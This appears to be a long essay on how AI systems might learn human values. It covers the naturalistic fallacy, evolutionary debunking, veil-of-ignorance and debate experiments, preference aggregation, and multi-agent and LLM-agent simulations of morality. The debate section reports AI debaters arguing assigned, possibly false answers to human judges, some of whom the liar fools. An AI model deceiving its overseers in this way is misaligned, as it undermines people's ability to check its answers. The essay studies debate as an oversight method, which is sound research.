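A stable answer can also rest on a false belief. Suppose a participant always refuses to give the kidney to a former heavy drinker because they believe past drinking ruins any transplant, even after years of sobriety. Ten refusals out of ten would give a response stability of 1. The participant would probably refuse an eleventh time too, but might change their answer if told how such transplants usually turn out.

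## Deciding which judgements an AI should follow

Suppose the participant who never gives a kidney to a former heavy drinker learns that past drinking doesn't ruin the transplant, and still refuses. The designer now has a stable judgement that doesn't depend on a medical mistake, though it may still be unfair. Collecting more answers would help the designer measure how firmly this person holds the view and how many others share it, but not decide whether a hospital's AI system should act on it.

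### The missing premise

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that designers often skip this step because the word "values" has two meanings. It can mean what people find desirable, which researchers can observe, or ethical principles, which they can't. Inferring ethical principles from observation alone is what philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy, as in "Few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical." A conclusion about right and wrong can't validly follow from a premise that only describes how people behave.

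Kim, Donaldson and Hooker discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. This went well because the pedestrians were considerate, but on a crowded New York street the wheelchair might have learned to jostle. Trainers can choose better-behaved people for it to learn from, but then the ethics comes from the trainers' own principles, which they ought to state and defend. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker think the same applies to the Moral Machine, whose designers made an ethical choice when they left race out of the dilemmas. The omission makes the results a poor record of people's prejudices, and nobody has checked whether the remaining preferences are any better.

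A value learner can avoid the fallacy by adding the premise that was missing:

1. Most people this hospital serves think the longest-waiting patient should get the kidney.
2. The hospital's AI system ought to follow the majority view on kidneys.
3. So it ought to give the kidney to the longest-waiting patient.

This argument is valid. Psychologists can test line 1, but somebody has to defend line 2.

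Kim, Donaldson and Hooker had already considered this reply in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They accept that adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values" makes the argument valid, but they think the premise is false. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. People don't even want to have all the values they observe in one another.

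This is a good objection to a machine that copies people, but a weaker one to Russell's machine, which tries to get people what they want. Someone who pads an expense claim may still want an honest accountant. The harder cases are those where people sincerely want something unjust. In 1838, Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote, and a machine that followed majorities would have helped enforce the decision. A duty to respect what people value therefore needs limits, and those limits can't come from the same survey data.

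Dearnaley avoids the fallacy by making claims only about what people value. When he writes that designers "should" do something, he sometimes means only that the customers will be happier. But somebody must still decide who the customers are and that their happiness is the goal. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argue more modestly. They allow that some actions may be objectively good whatever people think of them, but nobody can yet train an AI system on that, while human judgements are at least available. This is probably the best practical argument for something like line 2, though it only supports starting with human judgements.

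Kim, Donaldson and Hooker prefer to derive principles from the logic of action and use observation to apply them. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would install security and nobody could get away with it. The thief therefore can't rationally believe that these reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them, so Kim, Donaldson and Hooker conclude that the theft is wrong. A survey could help establish what people believe the shop would do.

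The test resembles the universalisation that some participants used in the fishing experiments, but its authority is supposed to come from the demand that reasons be consistent in this way, not from how many people use it. That demand is itself an "ought", and many philosophers doubt that a thief's main failing is logical. So this approach also needs a premise that no experiment can provide.

### Should an AI inherit what evolution explains?

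The philosophers Dale and Saad raise a different doubt, about where the judgements came from. If you believed that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovered that someone had slipped you a pill designed to produce that belief, the belief might still be true by luck, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection acted like the pill. It favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were true, so the fact that we hold them is no evidence that they are right.

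Dale and Saad describe versions of the argument that target particular values, including the wish for retribution, the preference for our own species, and moral rules that forbid an act even when it would do the most good. Other versions target all moral values. If any version succeeds, an AI system trained on human verdicts learns the values that version undermines.

The sweeping version gives designers little guidance. If every value is suspect, so is the judgement that an AI shouldn't have suspect values, and a designer has no reason to prefer another target. Narrower versions avoid this problem because they cast doubt on only some values, and designers can use the others to criticise those.

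A better reply compares morality with etiquette. The history of table manners couldn't show that we are all wrong about them, because people's attitudes determine what good manners are. According to constructivism, moral facts also depend on people's attitudes, once those attitudes have gone through a suitable process of reflection. If so, there is no independent moral truth for natural selection to have led us away from. This reply particularly suits a value learner, which is meant to find out what people value. The evolutionary explanation of why parents love their children gives it no reason to discount that love.

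Dale and Saad show that this reply doesn't protect every value. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief if they knew its full evolutionary history. By the constructivist's own standard, that history then counts against the belief. So a value's origin matters when the people who hold it would, on reflection, think it matters.

It would be risky to let an AI system decide alone which judgements to follow. Dale and Saad point out that responding correctly to debunking arguments won't make a dangerous AI safe, but responding wrongly could make a safe one dangerous. For example, a system that learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribalism might reject loyalty to friends and family for the same reason. They would therefore rather have systems that change their values too little than too much, provided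 people can correct them.

Dale and Saad's own suggestion is a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. To test it, they propose giving the members fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad has nothing to do with moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing. The design assumes that doing nothing is safe, which Dale and Saad concede is not true on a motorway.

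### Idealisation comes back

"What people would think on reflection" is what the empirical proposals were meant to do without. They keep needing it anyway.

Correcting errors is the obvious case. A designer who removes a participant's bias towards the left-hand patient assumes that the participant would approve. When evolved tastes harm people, Dearnaley falls back on something like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and he adds that the people it imagines should be "more evolved". He would perhaps stop the extrapolation after a certain distance instead of running it until it converges.

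An AI also has to follow hypothetical judgements in unfamiliar cases, because nobody has judged those cases yet. Sotala's learner has to estimate how someone would feel about living in a world they have never seen, and virtual bargaining relies on what an absent neighbour would agree to.

The problem also comes up when people change their answers. Preferring the later answer because the person had thought about it means assuming that the thinking helped. Sotala's rule of judging by present values avoids that assumption, but it could make an AI follow a view that the person would give up after reading one page about transplants.

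Muehlhauser and Helm surveyed much of the same psychology in 2012 and recommended full idealisation. They relied on one experiment, in which feeling clean changed people's moral judgements, that has since failed to replicate, but their argument doesn't depend on it. People sometimes wish they had different desires. Mary, for example, wants cake but wishes she didn't. Muehlhauser and Helm hope that extrapolating such wishes would allow moral progress, remove contradictions within each person and bring different people closer together. In their example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, but their desires may converge once both learn that neither exists.

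The example shows that whoever specifies "full information" must first decide what is true, and billions of people would reject this specification.

Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest looking for people's values in the brain. Neuroscientists distinguish a system that repeats whatever worked before from one that plans by predicting outcomes. If the planning system's valuations are more consistent, researchers might read a person's values from them and treat departures as errors. An experiment could establish that they are more consistent, but it would not settle whether they are the person's own values. On that question, Muehlhauser and Helm appeal to what we would endorse if we understood our brains better.

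So both camps idealise, and they differ mostly in how far they go. The distance matters because someone can check a short step. It takes a minute to tell a participant the facts about transplants and ask what they now think, but nobody can arrange for humanity to have "grown up farther together" and then ask the same question.

### Testing debate on people

Irving and Askell call for social scientists to run such checks. They define human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, corrected by reflection, and they want experiments on which methods of reflection work. Their main example is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Irving and Askell hope that honesty is the best strategy, because an opponent can expose a lie.

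Debate could also make things worse. A prejudiced judge may reward arguments that support the prejudice, and the AI systems would learn to make them. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only with judges above some level of ability. They proposed testing this with people as the debaters, because AI systems in 2019 couldn't debate well enough.

Irving and Askell had tried debate informally. In one game, two people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to a judge who couldn't see the picture. The honest player usually won. In a debate about theoretical computer science, however, the judge believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't notice. In the next debate, they let the judge ask questions.

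Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right after 84 per cent of human debates and 74 per cent of human consultancies. With AI systems in those roles, there was no real difference (78 and 80 per cent). *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported better results with more persuasive AI debaters, with human judges right in 88 per cent of debates and 78 per cent of consultancies.

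A method of reflection should also work on people who start with firm, mistaken views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, and both groups judged factual claims more accurately after debates than after consultancies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

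| What participants saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate, judged alone | 41.3 per cent | 57.6 per cent |
| A debate, before a group discussion with other people | 52.0 per cent | 63.0 per cent |
| A debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5 per cent | 54.3 per cent |
| A consultancy | 51.3 per cent | 48.8 per cent |

Only the gain in the top row was statistically significant, and part of it may be luck, because that group started unusually low. The group's percentages fit 53 right answers out of 92, a score that random guessing would match or beat nearly one time in ten. Still, accuracy rose in all three groups that read debates, so debate probably helps somewhat.

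Discussion afterwards barely changed accuracy in the human groups, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Combining separate verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each judge's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it.

The results for AI judges are relevant to Dale and Saad's parliament, which they illustrate with three copies of GPT-4 trained to have different outlooks. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges, some of which they had prompted to hold the false belief. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority with the true belief gave up the right answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those with the false belief switched to the right answer 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent respectively. A parliament of copies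 may therefore be less diverse than it looks, and it seems safer to have the members vote separately than to have them discuss the question.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Moral questions have no answer key, but researchers could still test whether debate removes an influence that nearly everyone agrees shouldn't count. Irving and Askell mention a study that sent about 5,000 job applications with randomly assigned names and found that white-sounding and Black-sounding names got different response rates. If debate works, the gap should shrink when employers judge the same applications after a debate, and researchers could measure that without knowing who deserved the job.

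### Choosing principles without knowing your place

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 2,508 participants in Britain, that tested Rawls's veil of ignorance on the choice of principles for an AI. Each participant joined a group with three computer programs, which most participants thought were people. The four players harvested trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible, by helping in the dense fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the others didn't.

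In four of the five studies, those who didn't know were more likely to help the disadvantaged. In the second study, with 890 people, ignorance multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6, which would raise a share of 40 per cent, for example, to about 63 per cent. The effect also appeared when participants steered a figure around a virtual field, and when they knew that the others were programs.

Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again, this time knowing their position. Some now stood to lose by repeating their choice. Among those who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66 per cent of the veil group repeated their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Among those who had first chosen the largest harvest, 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the others did so. This is some evidence in favour of helping the worst-off,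 for anyone who wants values that survive reflection.

The fifth study found no clear effect on the choice. Its participants saw the same charts, but the principles were called "Principle A" and "Principle B". Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need words to reason morally. The word "disadvantaged" may also have prompted the answer. Participants who mentioned fairness when explaining their choice were far more likely to have helped the disadvantaged, but they explained it afterwards, and people are good at inventing reasons.

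Earlier experiments seem to point the other way. Across seven experiments with more than 6,000 people, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) found in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* that participants who had first reasoned behind a veil made more utilitarian choices, including on a policy for self-driving cars. In the car exercise, they had a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the car swerved and a 9 in 10 chance if it didn't. *Moral Decision Making* objects that this makes the exercise a matter of personal risk, because the instructions fixed the odds and told participants to answer from a purely self-interested perspective.

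The two results are compatible, though. Somebody dies whichever way the car goes, so the worst-off person does equally badly under both policies and only the number of deaths differs. The harvesting game made people choose between helping the worst-off and increasing the total. A designer who wants to know what people prefer behind the veil has to use cases where those two aims conflict.

The veil can reduce self-interest. During the pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, who should get a scarce ventilator. Older participants opposed favouring the young, but their opposition reversed when they imagined not knowing their own age. However, the experiment can't establish that the veil should hide age. The designer chooses which facts to hide, and that choice can decide the result.

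### Three flatmates and an assistant

Irving and Askell expect people to keep disagreeing even after unlimited reflection, so an AI that serves several people needs a way to combine their views.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cem share a flat and an AI assistant that hears their conversations. It could keep a record of everything, of nothing, or only of appointments. Ada has a poor memory and would love a full record. Ben and Cem care more about privacy. Each rates the three policies on a scale where 0 is as good as having no assistant.

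| What the assistant keeps | Ada | Ben | Cem | Average | First-choice votes | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 2 | 2 | **8** | 1 | 80 |
| Nothing | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 | **2** | 49 |
| Appointments | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 | 0 | **150** |

Averaging picks the full record, voting picks no record, and Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of gains, picks appointments.

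Averaging relies on the judgement that a large benefit to Ada can outweigh smaller benefits to two other people. It also treats a point on her scale as equal to a point on Ben's, which rewards people who exaggerate. If Ada had the same preferences but halved all her ratings, the totals would be 14, 14.5 and 13, and the assistant would keep nothing.

Voting avoids comparing scales by ignoring how much each person cares, so Ada's need for a memory aid counts for no more than a mild preference. Researchers have used the Moral Machine data to build a voting model for self-driving cars. It is based on the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each person ranks it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object to inferring that an option is right because it got the most points, and the Pennsylvania vote shows why.

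Voting also has a mathematical difficulty. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) notes that Arrow's theorem implies that no AI system can treat all its users and supervisors equally. This holds only if the system must also meet Arrow's other conditions. With three or more options, its voting rule must work for every set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only how people rank those two. Under any rule that meets these conditions, one person's ranking decides everything. The Borda count treats people equally, but adding a third option can change which of the other two comes out ahead. A designer therefore has to give up either equal treatment or one of the other conditions.

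If Ada halves her ratings, the result of bargaining doesn't change, because every product is halved. The value judgement is in the zero point, which treats whatever each person would have without a deal as a fair place to start. Suppose Ada can afford a private assistant worth 5 to her. Her gains from the full record and from appointments fall to 15 and 1, and she would refuse the policy of keeping nothing. The products become 60 and 25, so the assistant now records everything because Ada has the money for an alternative.

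A veil of ignorance wouldn't settle the matter either. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three would get the highest expected rating from the full record, but someone who wanted to protect the worst-off would choose appointments, where the lowest rating is 5 instead of 2 or 1. Irving and Askell suggest that a machine can often wait while people who disagree deliberate further. Here, waiting would leave all three without an assistant, which they each like less than any of the policies.

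These calculations also leave out the flatmates' guests, whose conversations the assistant would record. Adding a column for them is easy, but somebody has to decide that the guests count.

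## Using multi-agent simulation to generate hypotheses

Ada, Ben and Cem's ratings describe what they want today. If the assistant starts recording everything, they may trust one another less, or behave better because they know there is a record, and in a year they may want something else. A survey can't show this because it reaches people only under present conditions. It also can't show which moral dispositions would spread or die out if food were short or most people were strangers.

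A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which many agents interact. Researchers can change one condition, such as how easily agents can leave a bad partner, and run the model again to see which ways of behaving spread. The results show that a disposition could arise or survive under those conditions, but not that it did so in human history, so researchers still have to test the resulting hypotheses on people. Simulations are useful to anyone who bases a value learner's prior on evolution, because a plausible explanation of how morality evolved may not work even in a model.

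### When reciprocators resist defectors

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Repeating the game changes this. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* that the same two players meet again. A reciprocator cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. A defector always defects. If *w* is 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average, and their expected totals are:

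| | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| A reciprocator earns | 30 | 9 |
| A defector earns | 14 | 10 |

In an evolutionary game, strategies that earn more leave more copies in the next generation. A lone defector among reciprocators earns 14 a partner while they earn 30 from one another, so defection doesn't spread. In general, reciprocators resist a rare defector when

3/(1 − w) > 5 + w/(1 − w),

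which simplifies to w > 0.5.

Reciprocity is harder to establish, because a lone reciprocator among defectors earns 9 while the defectors earn 10. If *p* is the share of reciprocators, they do better than defectors when 30p + 9(1 − p) > 14p + 10(1 − p), which simplifies to *p* > 1/17, or about 6 per cent. If *w* falls to 0.6, reciprocators must make up more than half the population to do better.

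Reciprocity depends on meeting the same people again, which is less likely in a large population. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, found that cooperation between randomly paired agents collapsed when the population grew from 20 to 40. Giving agents fixed partners restored it. Gossip had a similar limit. When each victim told four random agents about a bad partner, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75 per cent to 1.3 per cent as the population grew a hundredfold. A public record kept that share near 93 per cent. This suggests the hypothesis that people's reputations in a city depend more on records than on gossip.

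### Fair shares from choosing partners

Tit-for-tat is a form of what *Free to choose* calls partner control, because the player retaliates to change how the partner behaves. People can often leave a partner instead, and *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) simulates what happens when they can.

The simulated population had 500 individuals. When working with a partner, some produced 2 units of a resource and others produced 1. When two individuals met, one set the split, and the other knew the offer and could refuse it. Individuals who gathered more had more offspring. Offspring inherited their parents' offers and minimum demands, with occasional mutations, but not their productivity. At the start, everyone offered nothing and accepted anything.

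When new partners were easy to find, the offers evolved until equally productive partners split the resource in half and unequal partners split it two to one. Two productive individuals make 4 units together, or 2 each, so a productive individual has no reason to accept less than 2 of the 3 units that a mixed pair makes. The less productive partner has no reason to offer more than 2, because it would get 1 unit with another partner. When finding a new partner took a long time, offers stayed low because refusing a poor offer meant a long wait.

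No agent in this model started out fair or had a preference for fairness, so the model offers a possible origin for proportional sharing. But Debove and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish biological evolution from cultural evolution. The difference matters for designing a value learner, because an inherited sense of fairness would be a safer universal prior than a local custom. The model also assumes that every agent knows every other agent's reputation. And hunter-gatherers often share meat regardless of who contributed what. Debove and colleagues suggest that good hunters may be rewarded later, or that a hunter who has eaten enough loses little by giving meat away. Either explanation could be true, but each makes the theory harder to refute.

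In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) tested part of the theory by having people choose between partners in a money-sharing game. Participants usually preferred the richer of two equally fair partners, but preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one. People therefore use fairness to choose partners, as the theory requires, though this doesn't show that partner choice made them fair.

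Small changes to a model's assumptions can also undo its result. In Kim and Lee's *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* (2023), two players bid for shares of a prize of uncertain size and get nothing if their bids add up to more than the prize. Players who dislike inequality bid less, reach agreement more often and earn more than purely self-interested players. But this advantage disappears if players are even slightly uncertain about which kind of opponent they face, so a hypothesis based on it would apply only where people can tell what others are like.

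### Learning to enforce a pointless rule

The agents in all these games already know how to cooperate, refuse or retaliate, whereas real people have to learn how to follow and enforce their society's rules. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to study this process.

Eight agents at a time moved around a grid eating berries of many colours, worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every further berry it ate was worth only 1 point. The delay made it very hard for the agents to learn which berry had caused the drop. Agents could also zap one another, in which case the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

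Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three sets of rules. The first had no taboos. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it was marked by a colour change that only the others could see. An agent that zapped a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third set added an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

Agents first stopped zapping unmarked neighbours, then became better at catching marked ones, and then learned to avoid the taboo berries. Without a taboo, they never learned to avoid the poison. They spent less time poisoned when a pointless taboo was added to the useful one. Köster and colleagues explain that spotting, chasing and zapping an offender is the same skill whatever the offence, so the pointless rule gave agents more practice. Consistent with this explanation, populations that punished more in early training later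 spent less time poisoned, although the relationship was clearer with one taboo than with two.

The researchers also put single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to zap the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. So they had learned this behaviour themselves and weren't just benefiting from well-behaved neighbours.

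The group as a whole benefited less. Each punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points, since the target lost 35 and the attacker gained 15. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and the extra rule clearly raised the group's total score in only two of them, both before the midpoint.

A table of payoffs for cooperating and defecting would not have shown this effect, because punishing in such a table is a choice that anyone can carry out. The team's 2022 summary, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, makes this case for using learning agents. But the experiment only covers how a society learns to enforce rules it already has, because the researchers, not the agents, chose the taboos. They also marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, whereas people who confront a queue-jumper usually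 get nothing for it.

It still suggests a problem for value learning. A machine watching these agents would see them punish violations of both taboos in the same way, so it couldn't tell from the punishments which taboo protected anyone. If it dismissed the pointless one as a mistake, it might weaken the enforcement of the useful one. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that AI systems may need to represent such silly rules to fit into human societies.

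### Four moral types in a hunter-gatherer world

LLM agents are simulated actors whose decisions are the output of a large language model. They can come closer to discussing a plan or wondering whether a neighbour is trustworthy than berry-eaters that learn by trial and error, which can do neither. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) placed LLM agents in a text-based hunter-gatherer world to find out which moral dispositions survive. ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, accepted the paper in 2026.

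Each agent's prompt gave it one of four moral types. Selfish agents wanted to live long and have many children, but did nothing for them. Kin-focused agents cared for their relatives and could rob or kill anyone else. Reciprocal agents helped those who would help in return. Universal agents cared about everyone, including those who had hurt them, and never robbed or fought.

Agents started with 20 health points and died if they ran out or reached the age of 20. Gathering plants was safe but yielded little. Hunting yielded more, but a quick kill usually took about four hunters, and whoever struck the last blow got all the meat and decided whether to share it. Agents lost 10 health points when they had a child, and the child started with only 3. Agents could also talk, give health points away, rob and fight.

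Every run began with two agents of each type and lasted 80 steps, enough for several generations. In the baseline, food was plentiful, agents could see one another's types, and they had two social rounds before each round of hunting and gathering. Three other settings each changed one of these conditions. A type survived a run if any of its members were alive at the end, so more than one type could survive.

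| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One social round | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival. In the baseline, kin-focused agents benefited from the universal agents' help and used the surplus for their families. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents shared with one another and shut out free-riders. With only one social round, kin-focused agents often failed to arrange hunts with others. One of them dropped from 15 health points to 5 by having a child. It then gave the child 2 more points and soon starved, and the child also died.

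The most interesting hypothesis concerns what Zhou and colleagues call the cost of moral judgment. Working out whom to trust takes time, and mistakes can turn allies away. Universal agents avoid both problems because they help everyone and others can easily see that they are harmless. They should therefore do best when others are hard to judge.

The evidence for this is weak. Zhou and colleagues say that universal agents led both with hidden types and with one social round, but by their own counts reciprocal agents led with one social round, by three runs to two. Reciprocal agents should also have done well in the baseline, where judging others was easy, yet they survived only two of the eight runs. The remaining support comes from the four runs with hidden types. Universal agents survived all of them, compared with four of the eight baseline runs. If those eight survivals had been distributed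 at random among the 12 runs, there would have been about a 14 per cent chance of all four hidden-type runs having one.

The kin-focused agents' collapse is more convincing. They survived six of the eight baseline runs but none of the eight runs with scarce food or one social round. A split that uneven in this direction would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, infer the agents' types from their behaviour, and it was right 89 per cent of the time. This fell to 78 per cent when the agents had no memory, but rewording the prompts made little difference. Kin-focused agents remained the most frequent survivors when Qwen-3.5 or Kimi-K2.5 replaced GPT-5-mini, and when runs started with 16 agents instead of eight. All these checks used the baseline, so they don't test whether the winning type changes when judging others becomes harder.

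### What the design builds in

Children in this simulation inherited their parent's type without mutation, so no new type could appear, and a selfish family could never become slightly less selfish. The study therefore tests selection among four types that the researchers wrote, and can't show how morality began. Debove and colleagues' simulation, which used much simpler agents, comes closer to answering that question because fair offers evolved in a population that started with none.

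Some of the results also follow from how Zhou and colleagues defined the types. They compare their selfish agents to fish, which have huge numbers of offspring and don't care for them. But an agent could hold at most 40 health points and lost 10 for each child, so it couldn't have hundreds. Selfish agents had only a few children and abandoned them as newborns with 3 points each. Most parents who did that would soon have no descendants, however they treated their neighbours.

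The prompts also supplied some of the agents' moral reasoning. The reciprocal prompt named reciprocal and universal agents as the ones to help. Every agent filled in a memory form with spaces for planning retaliation and choosing allies for it, and an instruction to start planning if a hunter hadn't shared the meat after three steps. In one run with scarce food, a reciprocal agent proposed killing both selfish agents before they became a threat. Zhou and colleagues present this as unscripted, but only the exact plan was, because the prompt had already divided the other agents into allies and outsiders.

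GPT-5-mini was also trained on a great deal of human writing about morality. In the same run, one selfish agent identified the other as its most dangerous competitor and attacked it repeatedly, until other agents killed them both. Zhou and colleagues call this self-purging and suggest that it helps explain why selfishness fails. The model may also have been continuing a story about a villain. A simulation can't distinguish between these explanations if its agents run on a model trained on such stories.

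Small changes in wording can also affect the results. When Wu and Xiao told LLM agents how many people had complained about a partner, they found no sign that population size affected the agents' response. It did when the message also gave the number as a percentage. The share of agents who gave to a partner they knew nothing about also rose from roughly 60 to 93 per cent within days, although the model's name hadn't changed. The direction of an effect was usually more stable than its size, so a hypothesis from LLM agents should be about which way people's behaviour will change.

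### From simulated followers to real ones

In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (April 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues went further by testing a simulated result on people. Their platform, S-Researcher, turns a research question into an experiment, runs it on LLM agents and writes a report. Researchers can step in at any stage.

They asked it how a leader's example affects cooperation. In the game it designed, four players each have 10 tokens and can put some into a common pot. The pot grows by 60 per cent and is then divided equally, so a player gets back 0.4 tokens for each token contributed, while the group gains 0.6. Followers see how many tokens the leader put in (2, 5 or 8) and whether the leader chose that amount or had to contribute it.

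The simulated followers gave more when the leader gave more, as one would expect. They also gave more when the leader had been forced to contribute than when the leader had freely chosen the same amount. Wang and colleagues then ran the experiment with 120 people and found both effects. Across the six conditions, the average contributions of agents and people correlated at 0.915.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because if agents and people both just followed the leader's example, their results would correlate highly over six conditions even if they disagreed about whether force mattered. The forced-leader effect is better evidence, because few people would have guessed it and it also appeared in the human data, though it was more than twice as strong in people as in agents. The agents' answers also varied 20 to 300 times less than people's, so the simulation was a poor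 guide to how much individuals differ.

The human data fit the proposed explanation less well. Wang and colleagues suggest that followers see a low voluntary contribution as selfish, but don't blame a leader who had no choice. If so, the gap should be largest when the leader gives 2 tokens and should shrink or reverse at 8, where a voluntary gift looks generous. In people, the gap was wider at 5 and 8 tokens than at 2. The pattern found in the simulation seems to be real, but the explanation for it seems doubtful.

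Even so, this is a harder test than building a model to match results that researchers already have. *Punish and Voice* describes one such simulation, in which agents who cared about norms had to reproduce the results of a laboratory game. Success shows that caring about norms could explain what people did, but researchers who know the results can keep adjusting a model until it fits.

### Making a prediction that could fail

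To test a simulated pattern on people, researchers need to say in advance what result would count against it. The silly-rule experiment is fairly easy to adapt, because people could play the same berry game. Researchers would randomly assign groups one taboo or two and predict that groups with two will spend less time poisoned. The prediction might well fail, since adults already know how to punish and may not need the practice. Making the zapping controls awkward to learn would test whether practice is what matters.

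The hypothesis about the cost of moral judgment takes more work to test. The pattern comes from only four runs with hidden types, so it first needs more simulations, with reworded prompts and other language models. A full run costs about $38, so a hundred more would cost about $3,800. If universal agents no longer gained from hidden types in those runs, there would be little reason to recruit human participants.

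If the pattern held up, the researchers would need to find people who resemble the types, because they can't give a person a moral character with a prompt. They could ask participants beforehand how much they would give for each amount a partner might give. Some people match their partner, and a few give generously whatever the partner does. The researchers would then put both kinds into groups with other players and let everyone choose partners for several rounds. In half of the groups, players would see everyone's past giving, while in the other half they would know only how partners had treated them.

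The hypothesis predicts that hiding the records will help unconditional givers relative to matchers. The repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests the opposite, because hidden records make it easier for free-riders to find new victims, and unconditional givers never stop giving. The researchers should record both predictions before they collect any data.

Suppose that unconditional givers earn 2 tokens less than matchers when records are visible, and the researchers predict that they will earn 1 token more when records are hidden, a change of 3. Players in the same group affect one another, so each group counts as one observation. If the difference in earnings varies between groups with a standard deviation of 6 tokens, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 0.05 threshold requires about

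2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6² / 3² ≈ 63

groups in each condition. With ten groups in each, the study would detect a real change of that size only about one time in five, so finding nothing would hardly count against the hypothesis.

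## Checking simulations against data from people

Treating a simulation as evidence about humans is reasonable only if it has already matched people in the respect that matters. Skipping the human experiment is tempting because running 63 groups of people in each condition takes a lot of time and money.

Suppose 100 villagers vote on whether to fence off a common pasture, and 70 vote yes. A simulation in which every agent votes yes gets 70 individual votes right but produces a unanimous result. If each agent instead votes yes with a probability of 0.7, the total will be about right, but only about 58 individual votes will match (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Matching individual answers and matching the group outcome are therefore separate tests, since a simulation can do better on one and worse on the other. Both simulations also used the known result. Predicting how the villagers would vote in public,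 before anyone had tried it, would be much harder.

### Matching individual answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults individually. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours. The participants then answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments, and they repeated these tasks two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 imitated each person based on what that person had said, excluding the answers it had to predict. The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes.

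| Source of the predicted answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35 per cent |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3 per cent |
| Model given only demographic details | 60.4 per cent |
| Model given the interview | 69.4 per cent |
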